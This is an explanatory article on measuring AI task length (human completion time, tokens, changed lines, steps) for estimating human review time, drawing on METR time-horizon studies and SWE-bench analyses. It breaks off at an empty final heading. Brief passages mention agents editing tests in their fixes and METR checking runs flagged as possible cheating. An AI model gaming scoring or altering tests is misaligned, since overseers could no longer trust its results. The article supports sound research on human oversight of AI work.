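# How to Measure the Length of an AI Task When Estimating Human Review Time: Human Completion Time, Output Size and Step Count

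## What "task length" can mean and why it matters for review

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as opening files and running programs, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies give agents whole jobs, such as repairing a fault in a program or drafting a market report, and a person then checks the result and decides whether to accept it. How much work a firm can safely hand over depends partly on whether checking time grows more slowly or faster than the length of the jobs. Many people who make claims about this do not give a unit for "length". A job may be long because a person would need days to do it or because the agent produced a lot of material, and a job that is long in one sense may be short in the other.

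One widely circulated argument mixes the two. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which the cost of having a machine carry out a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.) The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all, so machines come to do more than people can afford to check. To support the claim that machine work is getting cheaper, they cite METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in their conclusion for the finding that the tasks the best agents can complete are "doubling on a sub-year cadence". Soon afterwards they write that each further unit of automated output needs checking by "a human reviewer pool that is structurally inelastic",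 meaning that its size hardly responds to demand.

A simpler version of the argument has spread. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article on the school's website, mentions the doubling of task length and the scarcity of human checking in consecutive sentences. In July 2026, Wu presented the argument in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026) at a town hall on the future of work held by the office of a California state senator.

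METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) later reported roughly sixfold growth in the nine months after that paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. An AI system's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which a statistical model predicts that the system will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Human completion time is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to do the task without the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this definition. In its 2026 note, METR warns against reading the time horizon as the time an AI can work on its own, as does *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software.

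*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of task, which makes it suitable for questions about capability. But reviewers have to read the output. Murray describes people going through AI output "line by line", and the number of lines has no fixed relation to the hours a person would need for the task. An expert might need two days to find a fault that can be repaired by changing one line, while a routine conversion of old files to a new format might fill thousands of lines that a person could have produced in an afternoon.

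The formal model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* does not supply the missing link. Its cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = w × t ÷ S

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's stock of experience, and t is the feedback delay, the time until the truth about the result comes out. For a compiler error, t is milliseconds; for a venture investment it is years. Neither the human completion time of the task nor the size of the output appears. Catalini and colleagues have a reason for this: they are pricing the period during which someone is answerable for an undetected mistake, which can be expensive even when the reading itself takes ten minutes. Longer tasks may well bring slower feedback too. That is a further premise, however, and without it a doubling of task length leaves the formula's answer where it was.

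### What a run leaves behind

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing program. The agent works in steps, and in each step it observes, decides and acts. One step may include several tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as opening a file or running a test. The agent writes text in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The action log is the full record of the run, including the agent's messages, its reasoning where that is visible, and the tool calls and their results.

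The deliverable is the finished product that the company asked for and the agent hands over. Here it is a code change, which programmers read as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. In other work, it might be a report or a spreadsheet.

Output size is the amount of material the AI produced, measured in tokens, words or changed lines. The number means little unless the reader knows what was counted. A token count for the whole run includes reasoning, commands and abandoned drafts, while a count of changed lines covers only the diff. The two counts can easily differ a hundredfold on the same task.

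Running time is the clock time an AI system spends working on a task. It depends on the speed of the hardware and on how many copies of the system work at once, so the same job can have different running times on different days. Review time is the working time a person spends judging AI work to a stated standard, excluding time the work spends in a queue. The standard is part of the definition because glancing at a diff to see whether it looks sensible takes less work than checking the same diff before it goes into a bank's payment system.

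### The growth exponent

Claims that review "keeps up" or "falls behind" are claims about growth, and one number can express them. It is the growth exponent, the power b in

review time = k × length^b

In the formula review time = kL^b, L is the task length. The constant k scales review time and depends on the reviewer, the standard and the unit. The exponent b determines how review time changes with length, so doubling the length multiplies review time by 2^b, whatever the starting length.

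If a job takes 40 minutes to review, doubling its length raises the review time to about 57 minutes when the exponent b is 0.5, 80 minutes when b is 1, and about 113 minutes when b is 1.5. Growth is sublinear when b is below 1, linear when b is 1, and superlinear when b is above 1. After three doublings, the review takes a little under two hours when b is 0.5, a little over five hours when b is 1, and about fifteen hours when b is 1.5.

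Changing the unit from hours to minutes alters k but not the exponent b, but changing the measure from hours to lines can alter b, because the number of lines may grow faster or slower than the number of hours from one job to the next. An exponent therefore describes how review time grows with one particular measure of length, and it is incomplete if quoted without that measure.

The paper uses "fixed" to mean that the total number of hours available for checking stays roughly the same. It observes that human time "does not scale with agentic output", and gives the example of a person who can judge one agent's work but not the work of a hundred agents running at once. Read literally, the press release's wording would instead give review an exponent of zero, so a month-long task would take no longer to check than an hour-long one, and the doubling of task length would put no strain on reviewers.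 According to the paper, monitoring tools and deliberate practice can increase the total hours available, while the loss of entry-level jobs, in which people learn to judge work, reduces them.

"Sublinear" can also correctly describe opposite forecasts. Catalini and colleagues write that verification capacity scales "sublinearly" while automated work scales linearly with computing power, so the supply of checking falls behind and it becomes harder to check everything. If review time grows sublinearly with task length, the demand for checking grows more slowly than the tasks do, which makes it easier to keep up.

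*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, measures a task's length in decision units, written E. It takes the size of the output to be of order E and argues that any meaningful check must inspect at least some fraction of the output, so verification time is at least a constant times E. In the terms used above, the exponent against decisions is 1 or more. According to the paper, the constant shrinks as the reviewer comes to trust the agent, but the amount of experience needed to learn how far to trust it also grows with E.

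Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. If reviewers sample a smaller share of the output as jobs get bigger, the supposed constant changes with job size and the bound fails, though the reviewers will probably miss more. The notation is also too loose, because output "of order E" strictly means an upper limit on how fast output grows, while the bound requires a lower limit. Even if the result holds, combining it with METR's doubling shows that review time doubles every few months only if an hour of human work contains about the same number of decisions in long tasks as in short ones.

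### Two invented jobs

The two coding jobs below show the effect of the choice of measure. Both are invented and use round figures.

| Measure | Small job | Large job | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8 |
| Changed lines in the diff | 60 | 600 | 10 |
| Output tokens, whole run | 30,000 | 480,000 | 16 |
| Steps | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Review time | 25 minutes | 125 minutes | 5 |

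Review time rises fivefold, from 25 to 125 minutes. Human completion time rises eightfold, so review time grows sublinearly with task length by that measure. Changed lines and output tokens also give sublinear growth, by a wider margin. The step count rises only fourfold, so review time grows superlinearly with the number of steps. The conclusions differ because the measures of length differ, while the review times are the same in every comparison.

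The table also shows that the measures are only loosely related. The agent writes 600 tokens per step on the small job and 2,400 on the large one, which could happen if it reasoned at greater length before each action. Assuming about ten tokens per line of code, the diff makes up 2% of what the agent wrote on the small job and a little over 1% on the large one. Reading only the diff is a very different job from reading the whole action log, and the token count is a poor guide to how much work the diff alone requires.

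The same figures bear on the claim that human capacity is fixed, because the amount of work a reviewer can check in a fixed time depends on job size and on how the work is measured. If a reviewer has six hours a day for checking, they can check 14.4 small jobs, or about 29 hours' worth of human work, but only 2.9 large jobs, or about 46 hours' worth. Moving from small to large jobs doubles the reviewer's daily capacity in changed lines, from 864 to 1,728, but reduces it in steps, from 720 to 576.

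### An order of work

Anyone who has to make or judge a claim about review time and task length can take the measurements in this order:

1. Time the human task. Find out how long a skilled person takes to do it without the AI, and whether the figure comes from a stopwatch or from a guess.
2. Size the output, and write down which material the count covers.
3. Count the steps, with a stated rule for what makes one step, and note whether the reviewer reads the action log at all.
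4. Separate padding from items to check. Items to check are the separate claims, decisions or changes in the work that could be wrong and matter. Padding is material that a reviewer must read or skip but that adds no such item and does not help in checking one.
5. Compare these lengths with observed review time, from people working to the standard that the claim assumes.
6. Convert the claim to the measure in question only after finding how fast the two measures grow against each other. In the invented jobs, changed lines grew tenfold while human completion time grew eightfold, and an exponent for one will not serve for the other.

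## Timing the task on people

Timing people gives a task a length that does not depend on how an AI system does it. METR has the best-documented procedure for this, and many claims about growing task length use its figures. The meaning of "an eight-hour task" in those claims depends on whom METR timed and which of their attempts it kept.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Like a new hire or a freelancer, they start each task without knowing the project. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a scheme that paid them extra for speed or success. A program scores both the people's and the agents'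 results.

The tasks in the original suite take people from seconds to many hours. Picking the one shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data, so that it runs about thirty times faster.

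METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish a task in 1, 3 and 9 hours and a fourth gives up after 10 hours, METR would record a three-hour task, because the cube root of 1 × 3 × 9 is 3. The ordinary average of the three successful times is 4 hours 20 minutes. One slow person has less influence on a geometric mean, which also suits the next stage of the calculation because that stage uses the logarithm of time.

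METR then runs the agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human completion time of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit supplies h and β separately for each agent. An equivalent form is easier to work out by hand:

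p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with an h of 2 hours and a β of 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness of the curve. For p = 80% and β = 1, this is a quarter of h. In the original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so any task length that AI "can do" needs to be quoted with its success rate.

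A time horizon measures difficulty, not running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

The curve also describes an average over tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same time can be much harder or easier for an AI, and the procedure does not ensure that they are similarly hard to review.

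### How many of the times METR measured

METR collected over 800 timed attempts for the original suite, totalling 2,529 hours of work. It used researchers' estimates instead of measured times for 21 of the 169 tasks.

That share has grown. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate, because METR could not get timed attempts or too few of them succeeded. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the longest tasks, where the strongest agents now work and the argument about review matters most.

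Version 1.1 changed the human time of 26 existing tasks and also added and removed tasks. Together, these revisions shifted the measured horizons of AI systems that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Long tasks take a lot of work to build and to time, which is why METR has not simply timed more people. In the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post complaining about the shortage of long tasks, one reply estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect. It adds that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, so a stranger can't simply sit down and do them. By early 2026 the suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. *I underestimated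 AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that METR published in November 2026, and covers both difficulty estimates and the timing of people in a single appendix. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as more open-ended than the old ones and "estimated to take humans far longer". Until a count of measured times shows otherwise, it is safer to assume that the lengths of the longest new tasks are mostly estimates.

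Open-ended tasks also need people to score them. In the older suite, a program decided whether each attempt succeeded. One new task asks AI models to design an evaluation, and METR's staff judged the designs and found none useful. For tasks like this, calculating a success rate requires someone to spend time reviewing every attempt.

### Whose time, and which attempts

The calculation in the invented example above leaves out the person who gave up after 10 hours. That loses the information that the task would take that person more than 10 hours. Even counting the attempt as finished at 10 hours raises the geometric mean from 3 hours to about 4.

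On the longer tasks in METR's original data, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, just over half, compared with 236 of 249 on the tasks that take seconds. Counting only successful attempts therefore lowers the measured times of long tasks more than those of short ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the failed attempts included, and the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

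ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias that METR's public data cannot confirm or rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the error grows with task length. That error would change the doubling time. It would also change a growth exponent for review time, whereas an error of the same proportion on every task would not.

The choice between a newcomer and an insider makes a bigger difference. When METR timed both groups on a small set of its own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises reading its two-hour tasks as taking a new hire or freelancer two hours, and thinks its figures probably overstate the time an expert would need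 on familiar work. Some other task sets use an insider's time instead, including SWE-bench Verified, whose ratings are meant to reflect it.

Reviewers are usually insiders, so a claim that compares their review time with a newcomer's completion time mixes two kinds of people. Suppose a newcomer needs four hours to learn a program before starting any job on it. A job that takes an insider 1 hour then takes the newcomer 5, and a job that takes an insider 8 hours takes the newcomer 12. Suppose also that review takes 30 minutes for the small job and 90 for the large one. Review time triples while the insider's completion time grows eightfold, so review grows sublinearly, with an exponent of about 0.5. The newcomer's completion time grows only 2.4-fold, so measured against that, review grows superlinearly, with an exponent of about 1.25.

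### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability from which pupils answered which questions correctly. They treated the tasks as questions and the AI systems as pupils, then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty.

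The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person three minutes are therefore about as hard for AI as tasks that take twenty-five. This makes a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The new curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all twelve scores that Nguyen and Fithian computed. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the two fits are nearly the same.

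There are few tasks to fit beyond about a day of human work. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the straight part of the curve to continue there, and say it could turn flat or steep again. They also cite earlier METR work in which human time correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but the same may not be true for legal memos or market reports.

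The flat stretch is a problem for methods that estimate human completion time without timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, then uses the same straight-line relation in reverse to convert that difficulty into a human time. Its forecasts have the 50% horizon doubling about every six months, close to METR's original figure. But the conversion doesn't work where the line is flat. A task with the difficulty typical of that stretch could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes, a fifteenfold range.

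Another proposal, from the replies to the post about the bigger benchmark, is to train AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, after calibrating them on tasks that people have done. The judges would have little data on long tasks, for which version 1.1 has five measured times. AI estimates also weaken the main reason for using human time in a claim about review, because a time derived from AI performance is no longer independent of the AI.

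### Long jobs made of short ones

METR counts work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few details is not one long task either, because many people could each take a section. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

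The rule is sensible for measuring capability, since an AI that can do one of the problems can probably do the other 999. But the reviewer still has to check a thousand answers, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each, or about two working weeks. METR would put the length of that job at one hour. In the haystack job, confirming a single needle may take a minute, but checking that the agent missed none means searching again. METR's rule gives both jobs a short length, though their review times are very different.

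A person studying review time should record how many parts a divisible job has and how long each part would take someone. If the parts are independent and each gets the same scrutiny, simple arithmetic makes review time proportional to the number of parts, which is an exponent of 1. Whether review time grows faster or slower than the work is an open question only when a single part gets longer.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the distinction matters more as jobs get longer. Several people could not usefully share the repair of one failing test, because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as building a simple browser game, can be divided a little, but the pieces keep interfering with each other. A month-long project can be divided fairly well, and several people working in parallel may finish it fastest. Cotra suspects that most software projects of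 many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be a rare exception.

In its extreme form, the argument implies that agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that no ticketing system records. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for strangers to do the parts might take two months.

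If month-long jobs are mostly bundles of smaller parts, review time should grow at least in proportion to the number of parts. Checking how the parts fit together adds more time. If any part could clash with any other, ten parts have 45 possible clashes and twenty have 190. How many of these a reviewer has to check depends on how well the design keeps the parts separate, and Cotra's reasons for doubting the extreme form of this view also suggest that some of them will matter.

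Cotra reports that a colleague suggested dealing with bundling by measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which might track a job's intrinsic difficulty better than one person's time. A project that takes one person 160 hours might take a team of five a single 40-hour week. This could well be a better measure for capability, because the sheer amount of work would no longer count as difficulty, but it is a worse one for estimating review time. If checking the finished project takes 20 hours, that is an eighth of the one person's time but half of the team's. If projects and teams grow together so that each project still takes a week, review time rises while the measured length stays the same.

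### Whether difficulty has a unit of time

Some critics reject measuring difficulty in hours. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* compares Claude Shannon's development of information theory, which took about five years, with Roald Amundsen's voyage through the Northwest Passage, which took about three. Measured in hours, Amundsen's feat would be three fifths as hard, which seems meaningless. Tasks can be hard because they need much calculation, much persuasion or a new idea, and the essay argues that one unit may not cover them all. Lewis (2026) similarly argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show that one AI system is better than another, but not how many times better.

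Several commenters accept the essay's point about meaning but defend the trend as an observation. One compares it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its training grows. Lower error brought many useful abilities, even though nobody had derived from first principles that it would. Another commenter argues that AI systems run into different limits from people, so a measure can be useful for AI even if it doesn't make sense of Shannon and Amundsen. The essay's author replies that there is much more evidence for scaling laws than for time horizons.

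Later evidence partly supports both sides. ErnestScribbler's checks barely changed the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match the abilities in their own analysis, once those are suitably rescaled. The published horizons match these abilities more closely than they match the horizons recomputed with the better curve. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its hours are doubtful.

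*WeirdML time horizons* applies the time-horizon method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, fitting GPT-5's results separately for low, middle and high target scores. The high targets gave shorter horizons than the low ones. The horizons should be roughly equal if human time corresponds consistently to difficulty for AI, although the post notes that bias in the estimate may explain some of the gap. The time-horizon trend is also a poor forecast of work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure, at 80% success, with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. They were converted into METR's hours from a general capability index, which adds error, but that error is very unlikely to account for a thirtyfold difference.

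The defence of the trend is strongest for the question METR built the trend to answer, which is how fast AI is improving on well-specified software tasks. The defence helps little with estimating review time, because the trend includes no review times, however regular it is. The objection also matters less for review than it first seems to, because estimating review time requires hours only as a measure of labour, and eight hours of labour is twice four hours whether or not the work is twice as difficult.

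### What human hours offer a reviewer

Human completion time does not depend on the AI's style. If one agent writes a three-page report and another takes thirty pages to reach the same findings, the task is the same length for both. Having the agent write more therefore cannot make the task look longer and its review look shorter by comparison.

Timing the task on people also measures how long the work would take without the AI. Suppose a firm has an agent try a job, spends R hours on review, and does the job itself in H hours if the result fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p and review always catches a failure, the firm's expected total time is R + (1 − p) × H hours. This is less than H only when R is less than p × H. For a ten-hour job and an agent that succeeds half the time, review has to take under five hours for the agent to save time.

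The H in that sum has to be the time the job would take the person who would otherwise do it. If the firm's own engineer works ten times as fast as the newcomer whose time a METR-style figure is based on, which is within the range METR measured, a ten-hour job takes one hour in house, and review has to take less than half an hour to be worthwhile. Applying hours from a published time horizon to a team of insiders will greatly overstate the time they save by reviewing the AI's work instead of doing the job themselves.

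These completion times don't measure how much a reviewer has to read. A person's eight hours include finding the relevant files, trying ideas that fail and waiting for programs to run, most of which a reviewer need not repeat. In the trading-tool task, a speed test can confirm the thirtyfold gain within minutes, but checking that the tool still does everything it did before may take an afternoon. METR's automatic scoring avoids human review for most runs, though its staff still check by hand the runs flagged as possible cheating. METR also found that agents' success drops substantially when scoring covers all of the work instead of only what a program can test.

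## Sizing what the AI produced

Ways to count an agent's output differ mainly in how much of the counted material a person reads.

| What is counted | What it includes | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | The agent's closing summary | Almost every reviewer; a hurried one may read nothing else |
| Deliverable | The whole report, spreadsheet or code change | Anyone checking the work before accepting it |
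| Changed lines and files | The diff, for code | Code reviewers |
| Output tokens | Everything the system wrote in the run, including reasoning, commands and abandoned drafts | Rarely anyone in full |
| Total tokens processed | Output tokens plus everything the model took in at every step | Nobody; it is mostly a billing figure |

Output other than code needs its own units. Reports and contracts can be measured in words. A spreadsheet with 5,000 rows and 20 columns has 100,000 cells, but if each column holds one formula copied down, the reviewer has 20 formulas to read.

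### Why total tokens say little about reading

AI providers usually bill by the token, so total tokens processed is often the easiest figure to get. A language model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and passes its actions to the tools) typically resends the whole action log at every step.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the log. After 50 steps the log holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed 2.45 million input tokens because it re-reads all the earlier steps at each new one. After 100 steps the log has doubled to 200,000 tokens, while the input has quadrupled to 9.9 million. A reviewer who reads the whole log has twice as much to read, so review time grows roughly as the square root of total tokens. It grows more slowly than the total only because the total includes the model's re-reading. A harness that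 drops or condenses old steps would lower the total without shortening the deliverable.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used while repairing software. Context the model had already seen was by far the largest category in every phase. It also cost the most, although providers charge much less for it than for new text. On average, agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code.

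### Tokens and human time

Bai and colleagues also tested whether token use follows human time. They ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. The benchmark, which OpenAI released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. Developers had estimated whether each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Only three tasks fell in the longest band, so Bai and colleagues merged the top two into "over an hour".

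The rank correlation between rated time and total tokens was 0.32, measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Token use overlapped between long and short tasks. Among the tasks rated over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes, though this is only about five tasks because the group has fewer than 50. Among the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

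Some of the weakness probably comes from the ratings. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. The four rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the ratings, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code. The ratings also use only three broad bands, so they don't show which tasks within a band take longer. Since total tokens are mostly repeated context, human time may track a cleaner measure of output somewhat better than 0.32 suggests.

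Token use also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the gap does not come from some of them attempting harder work. A firm's figure for review minutes per million tokens on one model will therefore be wrong for another.

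Token use also varies when the same model repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues write in their abstract that runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times, which is the most extreme case. The typical difference is about two times. They calculated this by dividing the cost of the most expensive of four runs by that of the cheapest, for each model and task, and averaging the ratios over the 500 tasks. The ratio depends on the number of runs and would be larger with twenty than with four. The twofold figure is more useful for planning, but the thirtyfold extreme is a reason not to measure a task's length from a single run.

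Accuracy rose modestly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the run that used the next fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used the most tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This repetition adds no time for a reviewer who checks only the diff.

This accidental variation lowers the estimated growth exponent, so review time tends to look more sublinear than it is when measured against tokens from single runs. The variation spreads out the measured lengths without changing review time, which makes a fitted line of review time against length too shallow. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution. If half of the variance in the logarithm of token counts is accidental, a true exponent of 1 appears as 0.5. Averaging four runs per task cuts the accidental variance to a quarter and raises the estimated exponent to about 0.8.

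Token counts are also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues had the agents inspect each task and forecast their own usage. The correlation between forecast and actual usage was 0.39 at best, and every model underestimated its usage. A manager who wants to schedule reviewers before the work begins can't rely on these forecasts.

### Reasoning settings, harnesses and tokenizers

Output tokens avoid the problem of repeated context, but the count still depends on choices unrelated to the task. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They counted each generated token once, including the model's reasoning. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, so Aggarwal and colleagues compared the settings on tasks that a model completed in full at every setting.

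Gemini 3.8 Flash completed five OSWorld 2.0 tasks at every setting, generating an average of 29,596 tokens per task at low, 34,446 at medium and 73,578 at high. GPT-6 Astra completed 13 at every setting, and its average rose from 7,878 tokens at low to 14,359 at the highest setting. The ratios of about 2.5 and 1.8 are rough because the samples are small and each model has its own set of tasks. Each model completed the same tasks at every setting, so someone who checks only the finished result has about the same amount to check whichever setting was used. Across all the configurations tested on the benchmark, the average ranged from 10,190 to 123,603 tokens per task.

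A model can produce more tokens while taking fewer actions. On an easier benchmark, raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning increased its output from 1,598 to 4,125 tokens per task but cut the average number of model calls from 56 to 32.5. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

The harness also affects how many tokens a model generates. GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning generated 1,751 tokens per task when Aggarwal and colleagues connected it directly, and 4,524 when they ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. It also scored lower in Codex, at 67.6% against 75.6%.

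The same text can have different token counts because each model has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and developers sometimes replace it. In its announcement *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic estimates that the model's new tokenizer turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes a similar note that Claude Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same text.

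A constant factor of this kind acts like a change of unit and does not affect the exponent, but changing the tokenizer partway through the data does. Suppose a team ran its short tasks on an old model and its long ones on a new model whose tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text. If the long deliverables have ten times as many words as the short ones, they have thirteen times as many tokens. If review time also rises tenfold, the exponent is 1 when fitted against words and about 0.9 when fitted against tokens.

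### Changed lines and rated time

For code, the diff is much closer to what a reviewer reads. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes with the fix that a person originally wrote, and Brand and Denain report the average size of these fixes for each band of rated human time.

| Rated human time | Share of tasks | Average changed lines in the human fix |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
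| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

On these tasks, the diff grows somewhat more slowly than the rated time. The geometric midpoints of the second and third bands are 30 minutes and two hours. Between them, time grows fourfold and changed lines grow about 3.6-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.9. The first band has no lower limit, so the exponent from the first band to the second depends on how long its typical task is assumed to take. It is about 0.74 if that task takes seven and a half minutes, and about 0.57 if it takes five.

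This is a rough link, based on three averages and on ratings that METR's small test suggests are too low. It also comes mostly from bug fixes, which make up 87% of the tasks according to an Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain. *RealSWE* (2026), which combines tasks from this benchmark and a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, reports that human changes average 187 lines for feature requests and 82 for bug fixes. It treats the larger size as a sign that features take more work, and every AI model tested did solve fewer of the feature requests. But an hour of work may yield more lines on a feature than on a fix, so the exponent above may not hold for features.

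The length of a request is not a reliable measure of the size of the result. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the median problem description is about as long in SWE-bench Verified (1,185 characters) as in SWE-bench Pro (1,226), but the average human fix is 14.3 changed lines across 1.25 files in Verified and 145.5 lines across 3.4 files in Pro.

AI systems also write longer diffs than people do for the same fix. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared the successful fixes of 28 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified with the human ones. They counted added and deleted lines, but not the unchanged context lines that a diff shows around each change. All 28 systems changed more lines than the human developers did, and the median system changed 121.78% more. At that rate, an AI system would change about 31 lines for a fix that took a person 14.

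Some of the excess lies outside the repair. Several systems left behind scripts they had written to reproduce the fault, or edits to tests. The four systems that did this most often also had the longest diffs, all more than ten times the human size. Luo and colleagues conclude that the raw size of these systems' diffs overstates how much production code a reviewer has to think about. Still, the median system added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, than the human fix did. Complexity rose much less than line count, so the two measures give different estimates of how much harder the AI's version is to check.

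The exponents would not change if every AI diff were 2.2 times as long as the human one, but more capable systems produce longer diffs relative to the human ones. Diffs from the twelve highest-ranked systems exceeded the human size by an average of 223%, compared with 118% for the twelve lowest-ranked. Instructing a system to keep its changes small made little difference. If firms give their longest jobs to their most capable systems, as is likely, changed lines could grow faster with human completion time than the human-written fixes suggest.

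### Lines of code as a measure of effort

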